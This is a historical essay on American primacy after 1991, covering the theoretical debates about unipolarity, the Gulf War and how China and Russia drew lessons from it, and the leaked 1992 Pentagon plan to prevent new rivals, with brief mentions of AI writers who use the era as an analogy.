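# The unipolar moment after 1991 and what the United States did with primacy

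## What unipolarity meant and what scholars expected of it

The "unipolar moment" refers to the years after the Cold War in which the United States had no rival of comparable power. For about four decades before that, the United States and the Soviet Union had faced each other as superpowers, each with its own alliance and nuclear arsenal. In the autumn of 1989 the Soviet Union let its client states in Eastern Europe break from its control, and the Berlin Wall fell that November. In December 1991 the Soviet Union itself broke up into fifteen states. Russia, the largest, kept a nuclear force that could destroy the United States but lost most of its ability to act far from its borders.

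The columnist Charles Krauthammer named the period in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1990/91, a year before the Soviet break-up, but few people agreed with him at the time. In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, Krauthammer (2002) recalled that most commentators had expected power to spread among several centres, including Japan and Germany. Senator Paul Tsongas said that the Cold War was over and Japan had won. The historian Paul Kennedy thought that the United States had taken on more than it could afford and was already in decline.

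The political scientist Nuno Monteiro later described the world that emerged as having three unequal tiers. Only the United States could fight a long war in any region of the globe. Below it were states that could hope to survive an all-out attack by anyone but could not carry a war far from home. Monteiro's 2011 article, *Unrest Assured*, put every other nuclear-armed state in this group: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. All other states, including Germany and Japan, could not deter the United States on their own. The ranking shows whether a government could make an American attack too dangerous to attempt, which mattered most to those in dispute with Washington. It looks odd to put North Korea above Germany, and reviewers objected to the ranking.

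### Unipolarity, primacy and balancing

Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state far exceeds every other in military and economic resources. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, used the term only for material capabilities and used "hegemony" and "empire" for relationships of influence or control, because a state can hold vast resources and still fail to get what it wants. Similarly, for Monteiro, other states still run their own foreign policies under unipolarity. A state strong enough to direct all of them would be a hegemon, and his theory would no longer apply.

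Primacy means both the position of the strongest state in a unipolar system and the strategy of keeping that position. A state can hold the position without adopting the strategy. Clarke (2021), in *Primacy in the Service of (Inter)national Security*, argued that after 1991 George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush each passed over a more modest strategy that would have matched commitments to resources. Acting alone is also a policy choice that unipolarity does not require. An essay from the Hoover Institution pointed out that the leading state in a unipolar system can still work through alliances and treaties, and that the strongest powers have often been the keenest on them.

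The remaining terms describe how other states respond to a stronger one. Hard balancing is building arms or forming military alliances to offset the stronger state. Soft balancing is using diplomacy, institutions, economic measures or denial of bases to make that state's actions harder without confronting it militarily, though scholars dispute whether this differs from ordinary bargaining. Bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing, is siding with the stronger state.

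### How large the gap was

The gap widened during the 1990s. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, described a decade in which Russia's economic and military decline accelerated and Japan stagnated. By 2002, in Krauthammer's reckoning, the United States was spending more on its armed forces than the next twenty countries combined. Ikenberry and colleagues compiled a fuller comparison for 2006, with output converted at market exchange rates:

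| State | Share of world output, 2006 (%) | Share of world military spending, 2006 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.5 | 46 |
| Japan | 9.1 | 4 |
| Germany | 6 | 3 |
| China | 5.5 | 4 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 5 |
| France | 4.6 | 5 |
| Russia | 2 | 3 |

The second column probably overstates the American position a decade earlier, because the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had pushed up American military spending by 2006. The economic lead was never as lopsided as the military one, and the figures in the first column depend on how output is measured. When output is adjusted for what money buys in each country, the American share falls to 22.5 per cent and China's rises to 9.7 per cent.

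Military spending was also a light burden on the American economy. It took about 4 per cent of output in 2006, against an average of nearly 10 per cent between 1950 and 1970, so the country could have spent much more. In 2004 it spent $75.5 billion on military research and development, while Britain, France, Germany and Japan together spent $10.5 billion.

Totals like these understate the difference in reach. Nineteenth-century Britain aimed for a navy as strong as the next two combined. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro counted eighteen countries with ocean-going war fleets and judged the American fleet larger than the other seventeen combined. American forces could also use more than 1,000 facilities in over 140 countries. The political scientist Barry Posen called the result "command of the commons", meaning military dominance of the sea, air and space. But other powers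 could still contest American forces in or near their own territory, above all where nuclear weapons came into play.

### Krauthammer's case for using the lead

Krauthammer saw American dominance as a temporary opportunity. He expected the main danger to come from small, hostile states armed with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and named Iraq as the model. He proposed denying such states the technology, disarming by force those that got it anyway, and building missile defences against any threat that remained. He believed only the United States could lead this effort, with as many allies as were willing to join.

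Some of this was forecast and some was advice. Krauthammer admitted in 2002 that he had been wrong to expect Americans to turn isolationist. He also thought that American leaders sought United Nations resolutions for their decisions mainly because voters at home liked them. If so, a president who waits for the Security Council may be responding to domestic opinion rather than to foreign governments.

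### Waltz and Layne on unchecked power

Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. He belonged to the realist school, which explains the conduct of states chiefly by the distribution of power among them. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, first published in 1993, he observed that no other country still held the United States in check, and he expected others, alone or together, to do so in time. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, published in 2000, he called unipolarity the least durable of all arrangements, for two reasons. The first was that a dominant state takes on too many tasks abroad and weakens itself. The second was that even if it acts with restraint, weaker states cannot be sure that it will continue to, so they look for ways to protect themselves.

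Waltz doubted that the United States would act with moderation. He argued that a constant threat had kept American policy steady, and that without one it would become capricious, driven by domestic pressure and ambition. He saw little reason to expect self-restraint, given the long record of American intervention in Central America, where no other power stood in the way. He thought good intentions would not help much, since a strong state would define peace and justice to its own liking.

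Christopher Layne had reached similar conclusions in a 1993 article predicting that new great powers would rise. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*, Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015) debated Monteiro's book and whether unipolarity causes war. Layne explained American conduct there by a "unipole's temptation": with no equal to fear, the leading state is easily lured into military adventures, and it also fights small states to warn larger ones. Monteiro replied that an argument based on the nature of a dominant state cannot explain why it fights in some years and not in others. His objection is fair, and it also applies to Waltz.

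Robert Jervis, as summarised by Ikenberry and colleagues, argued that a state's interests and fears tend to grow with its power. People who like their present situation worry more about losing it. A leading state might therefore set out to change the world around it even though the world already suits it. Earlier theorists had mostly ignored this possibility because they assumed that the state at the top would be satisfied.

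### Wohlforth on why nobody would balance

By the end of the 1990s no coalition had formed against the United States. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that none would for decades because the gap in power was too wide. Any policy that depended on beating the United States in a war or a long rivalry was hopeless, and a state that tried one would draw American hostility long before it was strong enough to withstand it. Siding with Washington was safer. Wohlforth also expected peace. Great powers had fought most often over who should lead, a question now settled, and the United States had both the means and the motive to keep up the alliances that stopped its partners from arming against one another. He thought the main danger to the system was that the United States might withdraw from its commitments abroad.

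Wohlforth and Waltz disagreed less than it seems, since both expected a balance of power to return one day. Waltz conceded that his theory could not say when, which makes his prediction hard to refute. He wrote that the new balance was coming slowly by the standards of his contemporaries but would seem to historians to have come in the blink of an eye. The cases can test the narrower questions of whether other states began to arm or ally against the United States during the 1990s and 2000s, and whether American conduct provoked them. The evidence would favour Wohlforth if they did not do so even during the most aggressive American actions, and Waltz if they did so early, while the United States was behaving mildly.

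### Ikenberry on a leader that binds itself

John Ikenberry's explanation for why states might not combine against a dominant power relied less on the size of its lead. He argued that after 1815, 1919 and 1945, the victors of great wars built institutions that limited their own power. Weaker states fear that a dominant state will coerce them, and its word alone does little to reassure them because it can change its mind. They need a credible commitment, a promise they believe because breaking it would be impossible or would hurt the dominant state. Shared rules and standing alliances increase that harm. The dominant state gives up some freedom of action, but others lose their reason to combine against it, and its position lasts longer.

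Waltz thought that this reversed cause and effect. He wrote that strong states create institutions and keep them for as long as they are useful, citing the Bretton Woods monetary system, which the United States had designed and which President Nixon abandoned in 1971 when it no longer served American interests. The Hoover Institution essay argued that a rising state can join the institutions and turn them against their founder, much as imperial Germany used free trade to undercut Britain. Monteiro noted that most of the institutions Ikenberry had in mind dated from the Cold War, when a Soviet threat gave all their members a reason to stay. In 1991 nobody knew whether they could bind the United States without that threat.

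Ikenberry and colleagues acknowledged that theory supported opposing predictions. A dominant state has the most reason to support an orderly world, because it gains the most from one, but it also has the most power to shift the burden onto others. Michael Mastanduno, writing on the world economy, concluded that the United States did both at once. Ikenberry's argument passes a serious test only if there is at least one case in which Washington accepted an outcome it disliked because a rule or an ally required it, when it could easily have refused.

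### Monteiro on wars with small, defiant states

Monteiro accepted that unipolarity rules out war between great powers, since there is only one, but he argued that it leaves small states at odds with that power without a protector. During the Cold War, a small state in conflict with one superpower could turn to the other, an option that ended with the Soviet collapse. Most small states in that position give way, but some resist, often because Washington has allied itself with a neighbour they already regard as an enemy. They have to defend themselves alone, and nuclear weapons are the surest way to do so.

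The leader has strong reasons to stop them, because it can no longer coerce or overthrow an opponent that has nuclear weapons. So it demands that the small state disarm. The small state may well resist, since disarming is a certain loss and defeat in war is only probable. The result is preventive war, which is fought to stop another state from becoming a greater threat later, when no attack is imminent. War can also start when the small state tests the leader with a limited move, such as seizing territory, and misjudges how much it will tolerate. Monteiro quoted Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, who said after his country's defeat in 1991, "We don't have a patron anymore."

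To support his argument, Monteiro counted the years the United States spent at war. From 1990 to 2011 it was at war in 13 of 22 years, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those 22 years made up less than a tenth of the country's history but included more than a quarter of its time at war. He also added up the years that each great power had existed in each period and calculated the share in which it was fighting another state. That share was 18 per cent for 1816 to 1945, 16 per cent for the Cold War, and 59 per cent afterwards.

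The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Those for the earlier periods average several states, some less warlike than others, while the last describes only one. Also, 11 of the 13 war years are consecutive, from 2001 to 2011. The Iraq war falls entirely within those years, so it adds none to the total. Without the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the only war years would be 1991 and 1999.

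Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, made a version of this objection, calling the measure a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan". The period was unusually peaceful by the number of wars worldwide or by the chance of dying in one. He also found it hard to connect Monteiro's reasoning to the Taliban, al-Qaeda and the White House of 2001, and noted that both wars soon became long campaigns against insurgents, which a theory of relations between states does little to explain. He thought unipolarity had "permitted but not dictated" the American interventions. If the wars were choices, Americans could learn from them, as they did after Korea and Vietnam, when Washington turned for a time to proxies and covert operations. Monteiro, by contrast, expected the fighting to continue for as long as American preponderance did.

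In the 2015 debate, Michael Beckley challenged the mechanism itself, noting that both superpowers had clashed with small states throughout the Cold War and that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. Monteiro answered that most of the defiant states already had programmes, and that losing a protector made a bomb more valuable to them and an attack on them less risky for Washington. He conceded, however, that he attributed only one of the period's major wars, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, to this mechanism, and he called it futile to compare how warlike different systems are. His argument therefore remains a plausible account of one war and several nuclear crises, but it explains much less of the 13 years of war in 22 than it first seemed to.

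Monteiro divided American strategy into defensive dominance, which preserves existing borders, alignments and the distribution of power; offensive dominance, which revises them in the leader's favour; and disengagement. In his 2011 article he treated the Kosovo war as a product of defensive dominance, but by 2014 he was using it as an example of offensive dominance. Since even he classified the war both ways, "defending the status quo" is a poor test of whether a state is showing restraint.

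### What would count as restraint

A better test of self-control is whether the United States gave up a gain it could have had. Inaction alone proves little. Sometimes Washington lacked the means, usually because the target could do unacceptable damage in return, and sometimes it lacked the interest. Beckley stressed the lack of interest. He argued that during the Cold War a quarrel anywhere could affect the contest with Moscow, whereas afterwards most quarrels affected nothing Americans cared about, so the United States became more able to intervene but less inclined to. Waltz explained the slow response to the war in Bosnia the same way. He argued that Washington stayed out until Senator Robert Dole made Bosnia an election issue, and that neither the delay nor the eventual action had much to do with self-control.

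Restraint is hard to distinguish from a lack of means, because a superpower can do almost anything if it accepts enough losses. A president who calls off an attack for fear of heavy casualties is closer to lacking the means than to showing restraint. Calling it off because allies object or a treaty forbids it is restraint, and the theories differ on whether to expect that when no rival backs the objection. The best evidence is therefore a decision in which officials had a workable option, wanted what it would bring, and turned it down for reasons they recorded at the time.

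The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam while the Soviet Union was at full strength, so an American intervention after 1991 shows that the loss of a rival freed American power only if Soviet protection of the target would probably have prevented it. Writers on AI now cite this period as a precedent for what a state might do if it alone led in advanced AI.

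## The Gulf War of 1991 and what other militaries learned from it

On 2 August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, its small, oil-rich neighbour, and within a week Saddam Hussein's government announced that it had annexed the country. The United Nations Security Council demanded a withdrawal and banned trade with Iraq. In November it adopted Resolution 678, which authorised member states to use "all necessary means" if Iraqi troops had not left by 15 January 1991. The Soviet Union could have vetoed the resolution but voted for it. *Desert Storm and Its Meaning* (Lambeth, 1992), a study of Moscow's reactions, notes that the Soviet government backed the coalition throughout, although Iraq was one of its main arms customers. This bears out Tariq Aziz's complaint that Iraq no longer had a patron. An American president might also have fought over Gulf oil during the Cold War, but would hardly have taken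 so many troops from the defence of West Germany to do so.

The air war began on 17 January and lasted 43 days. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, counted about 40,000 attack flights and 50,000 support flights. Bombing brought down Iraq's electricity grid and damaged up to 80 per cent of its oil-refining capacity. It did not drive Iraq out of Kuwait, though some planners had hoped it would. On 24 February US Marines attacked the Iraqi line near the coast while a larger force swung around its western end through open desert. The conscripts holding the line surrendered in large numbers. By 26 February coalition troops had reached Kuwait City and the heaviest American units had turned on the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops. President George H. W. Bush stopped the war after 100 hours of ground combat.

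The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, 148 of them American. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, put this at fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Nobody has a reliable count of the Iraqi dead, or even of the Iraqi troops in Kuwait, but equipment losses show roughly how one-sided the fighting was. The US VII Corps, which made the main attack, destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles of any kind to enemy fire. In January 1991 Washington did not know how large its military lead was, and every published forecast of coalition casualties proved too high, the best by a factor of three and most by more than ten.

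### What the new technology did

In Iraq's air defence network, radars found aircraft, command centres chose targets, and missile and gun crews fired. The F-117 "stealth" bomber had a shape and coating that returned little radar energy to the receiver, so it could approach defended targets with less risk of detection. Other aircraft jammed the radars or fired missiles that homed in on them. Guns and heat-seeking missiles still made low flying dangerous, so commanders soon kept most aircraft high. The number of aircraft shot down or damaged fell from 6.2 a day in the first five days to about 1.5 a day afterwards.

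Bombing from high altitude was less accurate. Unguided bombs drifted with the wind. A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that an aircraft shines on the target, and cloud, smoke or dust can hide the spot. Guided bombs were still much better against small targets. In a small sample of bridges, crews needed far fewer guided bombs than unguided ones to bring a bridge down.

Satellite navigation mattered most on the ground. A Global Positioning System receiver works out its position from the timing of signals from several satellites, so columns of vehicles could hold their course across a desert without landmarks. The Tomahawk cruise missile did not yet use the system. It compared the ground below with a stored map, and flat desert had few features to match. The navy added satellite guidance after the war.

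Surveillance aircraft and satellites found targets for all these weapons. Lambeth quoted an interim report by the Soviet General Staff, which concluded that nobody had previously combined reconnaissance, communications, jamming and conventional firepower into a single system. But by the end of the air campaign, American intelligence had identified fewer than 15 per cent of Iraq's nuclear-related sites, and the crews hunting mobile Scud missile launchers had no confirmed kills.

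### The Battle of 73 Easting

Thermal sights, which form an image from heat instead of visible light, proved valuable in tank battles. On the afternoon of 26 February, three company-sized units of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, with 68 armoured vehicles, met a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm near a map line called 73 Easting. The leading unit, which had 9 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, and their fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

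Biddle reconstructed how this happened. During weeks of air attack, Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles, which were the bombers' main targets, and to run for shelter when explosions began. Iraqi observation posts sent no warning of the American advance, so many crews mistook the first tank rounds for an air raid. Those who climbed back in could see little through the sand, while thermal sights let American gunners see more than 1,600 metres further. The Iraqis had also parked behind heaps of loose sand instead of digging their vehicles in below ground. The heaps were visible from thousands of metres away, and American rounds passed through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. The Americans hit with 182 of their 215 shots.

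### Why the victory was so lopsided

The cause of the war's outcome matters because the Pentagon used the war as its benchmark for later planning, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, has since used it as an analogy for a technological lead. Most early accounts credited technology. Others, including the political scientist John Mueller, whom Biddle quoted as saying "The Americans gave a war and no one showed up," thought the Iraqis had simply not fought.

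Biddle rejected both explanations. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and he estimated that at least 600 of them fought, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. The brigade at 73 Easting returned fire, and its division counterattacked after dark. As for technology, Marines in 1960s tanks without thermal sights lost fewer tanks than the army did in its newest ones. At the army's desert training centre in California, American units with the same new tanks almost always lost to a mock enemy with simulated Soviet tanks. The mock enemy made very few mistakes, though it also knew the ground better.

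His own explanation was that advanced weapons punish mistakes far more severely than older ones did. He tested it with computer simulations of 73 Easting, run by the US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, in which the analysts corrected Iraqi errors or removed American advantages:

| Iraqi errors | American attack | American vehicles lost, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed positions and no warning | As in the real battle | 2 |
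| Exposed positions only | As in the real battle | about 2 |
| No warning only | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | almost 50 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | Without thermal sights | 16 |
| Exposed positions only | Without thermal sights | 39 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | Without thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | In a straggling formation | more than 25 |

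In a model of one battle, the Americans, with all their equipment and a good formation, won with few losses if the Iraqis made even one of the two errors, but lost most of their vehicles if the Iraqis made neither. These results depend on how the model's designers expected a well-prepared defender to behave. The Marines' light losses don't depend on any model, and they are hard to explain if the best equipment kept casualties down. Biddle's argument seems stronger to me, at least for the ground war.

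How much the bombing contributed is harder to settle. Daryl Press argued in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* that the air campaign did not seriously weaken Iraqi movement, command, supply, morale or numbers. A blog post, *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), called his evidence inconclusive. The figures Biddle used support Press only for some units. Bombing destroyed about 48 per cent of the Iraqi tanks in the theatre, but less than 24 per cent of the Republican Guard's. The Guard did much of the serious fighting, and these losses were too small to explain its defeat, although the bombing helped by keeping crews out of their vehicles.

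GAO's auditors examined the claims made for particular weapons. Guided munitions made up 8 per cent of the munitions used but 84 per cent of the cost. An unguided bomb cost $649 on average, and a laser-guided one more than $30,000. The Pentagon had reported that 80 per cent of the F-117's bombs hit their targets, but GAO put the rate at between 41 and 60 per cent. The maker of the most advanced laser-guidance system advertised "one target, one bomb", but in a sample of 20 targets, crews dropped an average of four bombs per target and never fewer than two. Iraq never hit an F-117, but F-117s flew only at night and at medium altitude, conditions in which few aircraft of any type were hit.

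Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked an earlier summary of these findings as terrible military advice. The magazine belongs to the Air Force Association, which is not a neutral party, but GAO's data did have large gaps. Damage reports covered only 357 of 862 strategic targets, and different aircraft often bombed the same target. The auditors showed that the Pentagon and its contractors had exaggerated, but they did not show that guided weapons worked badly.

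### Why Bush stopped short of Baghdad

With the Iraqi army in the south broken, Bush could have sent troops on to Baghdad. He wanted Saddam gone, and in mid-February had publicly urged Iraqis to force him out. *Why We Didn't Remove Saddam* (1998), by Bush and his former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, explained why he did not. They wrote that the Arab members would have deserted the coalition, that an invasion would have exceeded the UN mandate and ruined the precedent they hoped to set, and that American troops might still have been occupying a hostile country in 1998. The version of the passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *this says it all* (2003) adds that capturing Saddam was probably impossible and that they saw no workable way out of an occupation.

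The Middle East Intelligence Bulletin (2001) gave two further reasons. Congress had authorised the war only narrowly, and the Pentagon official Paul Wolfowitz said this discouraged the administration from considering a wider aim. Scowcroft argued that only Saddam, or an equally brutal ruler, could hold Iraq together and preserve the balance of power in the Gulf.

Bush's decision not to go on to Baghdad was mostly prudence. He thought an occupation would be more trouble than it was worth, a judgement that his son's administration did not share in 2003. His deference to the UN and to Arab allies was closer to restraint, because no rival power backed their objections. Resolution 678 also authorized force to restore peace and security in the region, and a president determined to take Baghdad could have stretched that wording to justify an invasion. Bush did not try, which is some evidence that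 he took the mandate seriously. But he also needed his allies' bases and ports, and the expected burden of an occupation was reason enough to stop. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether rules or allies would have kept him from taking an easy gain.

The timing of the ceasefire was a separate decision, and here Bush did give up a military gain within reach out of concern for opinion. Geoffrey Wawro, in HuffPost's *Desert Storm Turns Twenty*, described fears in Washington of another "highway of death", like the road where aircraft had destroyed a column of Iraqis fleeing Kuwait. Bush worried that people would accuse him of butchering beaten men. Large numbers of Republican Guard tanks escaped across the Euphrates. Saddam stayed in power, and *A Hope, Not a Policy*, a history of what followed, describes American fears that he would rebuild his army and return with nuclear weapons.

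### China's new military strategy

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, began an army-wide study of the war within days of its end. Fravel (2018) traces the results in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*. In 1991 the General Staff recommended new research on strategy in light of the war. That June Jiang Zemin, the Communist Party leader, said China lagged far behind in weapons and that some of the gaps were growing. At a conference in December 1992 General Zhang Zhen called the Gulf War representative of future wars. On 13 January 1993 Jiang announced a new guideline, under which the army would prepare to win "local wars under modern especially high-technology conditions", with Taiwan as the main concern.

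The guideline called for the army, navy and air force to fight as one force. It led to a new training programme in 1995, new operational rules in 1999, and two rounds of cuts, in 1997 and 2003, that removed 700,000 troops.

Fravel's evidence that the war caused the change is strong. Chinese leaders cited the war in their own reports, and they considered their surroundings safer than ever, so a new threat nearby does not explain the change. He attributed the delay of almost two years between the war and the change to the split in the party after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, which ended only in late 1992. But China had already decided in December 1988 to prepare for local wars instead of a Soviet invasion. It drew on the Gulf War to decide how to fight such wars and with what forces, which the 1988 strategy had left open.

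Chinese planners may not have drawn the right lesson from the war. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argued that they took joint operations as the main lesson and paid too little attention to Biddle's point about skill, although they mentioned the need for better personnel.

China's response gives some support to Waltz, who expected other states to react even to a restrained leader. China was reacting to a war that the United States had fought against another country with UN approval. But new doctrine costs little compared with new weapons, and China's large military build-up came later.

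### Russia's conclusions and its lack of money

Soviet officers had reason to worry about Iraq's defeat, since Iraq had used their weapons and some of their methods. Lambeth quoted a Soviet pilot who said that in a real war he and his colleagues would be "cannon fodder". Analysts in Moscow concluded that air power had become decisive and that their layered air defences were vulnerable. Few of these ideas were new. In the early 1980s, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov had already predicted a revolution in conventional weapons. Moscow could do little in response because the Soviet state was collapsing, and in 1992 the defence industry expected almost no production orders.

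Russia changed its military doctrine after the war. Felker (1994), in *Oz Revisited*, a thesis written at a US Air Force school, linked the draft of May 1992 to the war. The draft dropped the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first and implied that Russia would answer conventional strikes on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons. Felker argued that Russian officers had watched precision weapons decide a war in its opening phase, with effects they had previously expected only from nuclear attack. The final doctrine of November 1993 gave priority in research to long-range precision strike, information systems and electronic warfare, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Russian Military's Strategy for "Sixth Generation" Warfare* (1994).

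The war probably explains Russia's concern about conventional strikes on its nuclear forces. It explains Russia's general reliance on nuclear weapons less well, because a disintegrating army and the loss of its Eastern European allies were reason enough for that. *The Soviet Military Views Operation Desert Storm*, an early American study, warned that Soviet writers were using the war's lessons for partisan ends.

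General Vladimir Slipchenko, by contrast, expected precision weapons to make nuclear weapons less important, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War*. Kipp (2012) wrote in *Russian Sixth Generation Warfare and Recent Developments* that Slipchenko coined the term "sixth generation warfare" after the Gulf War to describe conventional war built around information technology. How much the Gulf War shaped his thinking is uncertain, because the analyst Tor Bukkvoll found that Slipchenko saw NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia as the historical turning point.

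### Hiding, irregular war and nuclear weapons

States that could not afford either China's reforms or Russia's research could learn cheaper methods from the war. Iraq's mobile missile launchers had survived by moving and hiding, and most of its nuclear sites had survived because nobody had found them. Later opponents of the United States scattered their forces, built decoys and fought as guerrillas. It is hard to credit the Gulf War with this, because weaker armies had always used these methods, and the North Vietnamese had used all of them against the United States.

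Another lesson, often attributed to the former Indian army chief Krishnaswami Sundarji, was that no state should fight the United States without nuclear weapons. The war gave this view some support, since neither Iraq's army, one of the largest in the world, nor its chemical weapons prevented the attack. But the nuclear programmes of India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iraq itself all began before 1991, and Beckley observes that no country has started a new one since, which counts against the idea that the war led many states to seek nuclear weapons. At most, it gave governments that already had a programme another reason not to trade it away.

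## The 1992 plan to prevent new rivals, and the defence cuts made alongside it

While foreign armies studied the Gulf War, Pentagon officials were working out how to keep the military lead it had revealed. They drafted a plan in the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that sets out what the American armed services should prepare for and buy. Someone leaked the draft to a reporter in March 1992, and it is still the bluntest official account of what the United States meant to do with its position. Critics accused the country of planning to dominate the world, yet the government cut its armed forces by about a third in the same years.

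### The draft and the leak

Work on the plan began before the Soviet Union fell. The National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008) traces it through declassified papers, beginning with slides for a June 1991 briefing by Paul Wolfowitz, the under secretary of defence for policy. The slides gave December as the expected completion date. A patchy first draft appeared in September. In its opening pages, an official named Abram Shulsky already called the United States the world's only superpower and wanted it to stay a "generation ahead" in weapons.

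The Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the next version was written. On 18 February 1992 Dale Vesser, a retired general who worked for Wolfowitz's deputy Lewis "Scooter" Libby, circulated *FY 94-99 Defense Planning Guidance Sections for Comment* to senior officials. Zalmay Khalilzad, also on Libby's staff, usually gets the credit for writing it. One recipient gave it to Patrick Tyler of *The New York Times*, telling him that a debate about strategy after the Cold War should be held in public. Tyler's story ran on 8 March.

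It was his second leak in a month. In February he had obtained a list of seven imaginary conflicts that the Pentagon was using to plan its forces, including wars with Iraq and North Korea and a campaign in Europe against a resurgent Russia. His source for the list thought the military was inventing alarming scenarios to protect its budget.

### How the plan was supposed to work

*Excerpts From Pentagon's Plan* (1992), published in The New York Times, lists two objectives. The first was to prevent the rise of a new rival on the scale of the Soviet Union. This meant stopping any hostile power from controlling a region rich enough to support a bid for global power. The drafters named Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union and the Persian Gulf area as such regions. The second objective was to deal with regional conflicts in ways that encouraged international law, democracy and open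 markets. The United States would decide which wrongs to address rather than try to right them all.

The states best placed to compete with the United States in 1992 were its allies in Western Europe and Japan, which had the money and the technology. The drafters wanted to make sure these allies never had a reason to compete. American protection would spare them the need for large forces of their own. In trade and other non-military matters, Washington would take enough account of their interests that they would not want to overturn the existing order. If that failed, American forces would be so strong that catching up would look hopeless. For this the drafters counted on "reconstitution", which meant keeping skeleton units, stored equipment and production lines from which the country could rebuild a much larger force. A Pentagon paper from March 1992 assumed seven or eight years' warning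 of a major threat.

The drafters recommended helping Russia and Ukraine because they thought prosperous democracies there would be the best protection against a hostile power regaining control of Soviet resources. In case that failed, they suggested security commitments to Eastern Europe.

Much of this anticipates Wohlforth's argument that a wide enough gap in power deters challengers. Like Ikenberry, the drafters understood that other states had to find American leadership worth accepting. But Ikenberry wanted the leading state to accept binding limits on its power, while the drafters wanted the United States ready to act alone whenever it could not organise a collective response. Japan and Germany would get protection and prosperity for as long as Washington chose to provide them. Waltz's doubt that weaker states would trust a leading state's restraint to last applies directly to this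 offer.

### The reaction

Senator Joseph Biden called the plan "nothing but a Pax Americana", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Cool to U.S. Sharing Its Power* (1992). Robert Byrd, another Democratic senator, called it "myopic, shallow and disappointing", as Tyler reported in *Senior U.S. Officials Assail Lone-Superpower Policy*. Republicans were divided. Patrick Buchanan, who was challenging President Bush for the party's nomination, thought it would lead to endless intervention in other people's quarrels.

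John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution told the *Los Angeles Times* that other countries would hedge against the United States if they thought it was trying to preserve its superiority. The plan would then produce the competition it was meant to prevent. The strategy also depended on reassuring other countries, which was harder once they had read that they were potential competitors. White House staff evidently saw the problem, because they advised Bush to tell the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, that America wanted a stronger and more united Europe.

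Krauthammer defended the draft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Lone Superpower* (1992) quotes his argument that Germany and Japan were "military midgets" because they could rely on American power, and that they would sensibly arm themselves if they no longer could. He and Steinbruner disagreed about whether allies feared American domination or American departure more. Even the French, who wanted a more independent European defence, did not ask American troops to leave, which gave Krauthammer's side some support.

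### What Libby changed

Bush said publicly that he had neither approved nor read the draft. Libby rewrote it, with Wolfowitz's help and under close supervision from Dick Cheney, the defence secretary. Within nine days of the leak the phrase about a "new rival" had disappeared. On 20 March Libby sent Cheney what he called "more defensible" language on acting alone, and argued that there was no major crisis in which America would lack at least some political support. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Wolfowitz approved the text in May. The administration did not publish it until January 1993, when Clinton was about to take office and the press paid little attention. The published version is Cheney (1993), in *Defense Strategy for the 1990s*, and it differs from the leaked extracts most clearly on three subjects:

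| Subject | Leaked draft, February 1992 | Published version, January 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | "prevent the re-emergence of a new rival" | "preclude any hostile power from dominating a region critical to our interests" |
| European defence | "prevent the emergence of European-only security arrangements which would undermine NATO" | "work increasingly with the other institutions emerging in Europe" |
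| India | "discourage Indian hegemonic aspirations" | "maintain constructive, cooperative relations with India and Pakistan" |

In May, Wolfowitz told Cheney that the new text was still "rather hard-hitting" and kept the substance Cheney had liked in February, although newspapers had reported that the Pentagon had dropped its goal of blocking new superpowers. Brands (2018), a historian who worked from the declassified record, agrees with Wolfowitz. He grants that the 1993 version did not explicitly repeat the aim of preventing a new hostile superpower but thinks the difference trivial. The published text is even closer to the draft than he allows. Cheney wrote that the strategy would help to prevent the emergence of a hostile power as threatening as the Soviet Union had been, and that the ability to rebuild forces would show any "potential rival" how hard it would be to catch up. He also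 kept the option of acting alone.

The 1993 version did make one important change. The leaked draft referred to discouraging the advanced industrial nations, including allies, from challenging American leadership. In the 1993 version, the states to be held back are nearly always "hostile" or "nondemocratic", so Japan and Germany no longer appear as possible opponents. This may have been only politeness, but it removed the part of the plan they had most reason to resent.

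### Openness or ambition

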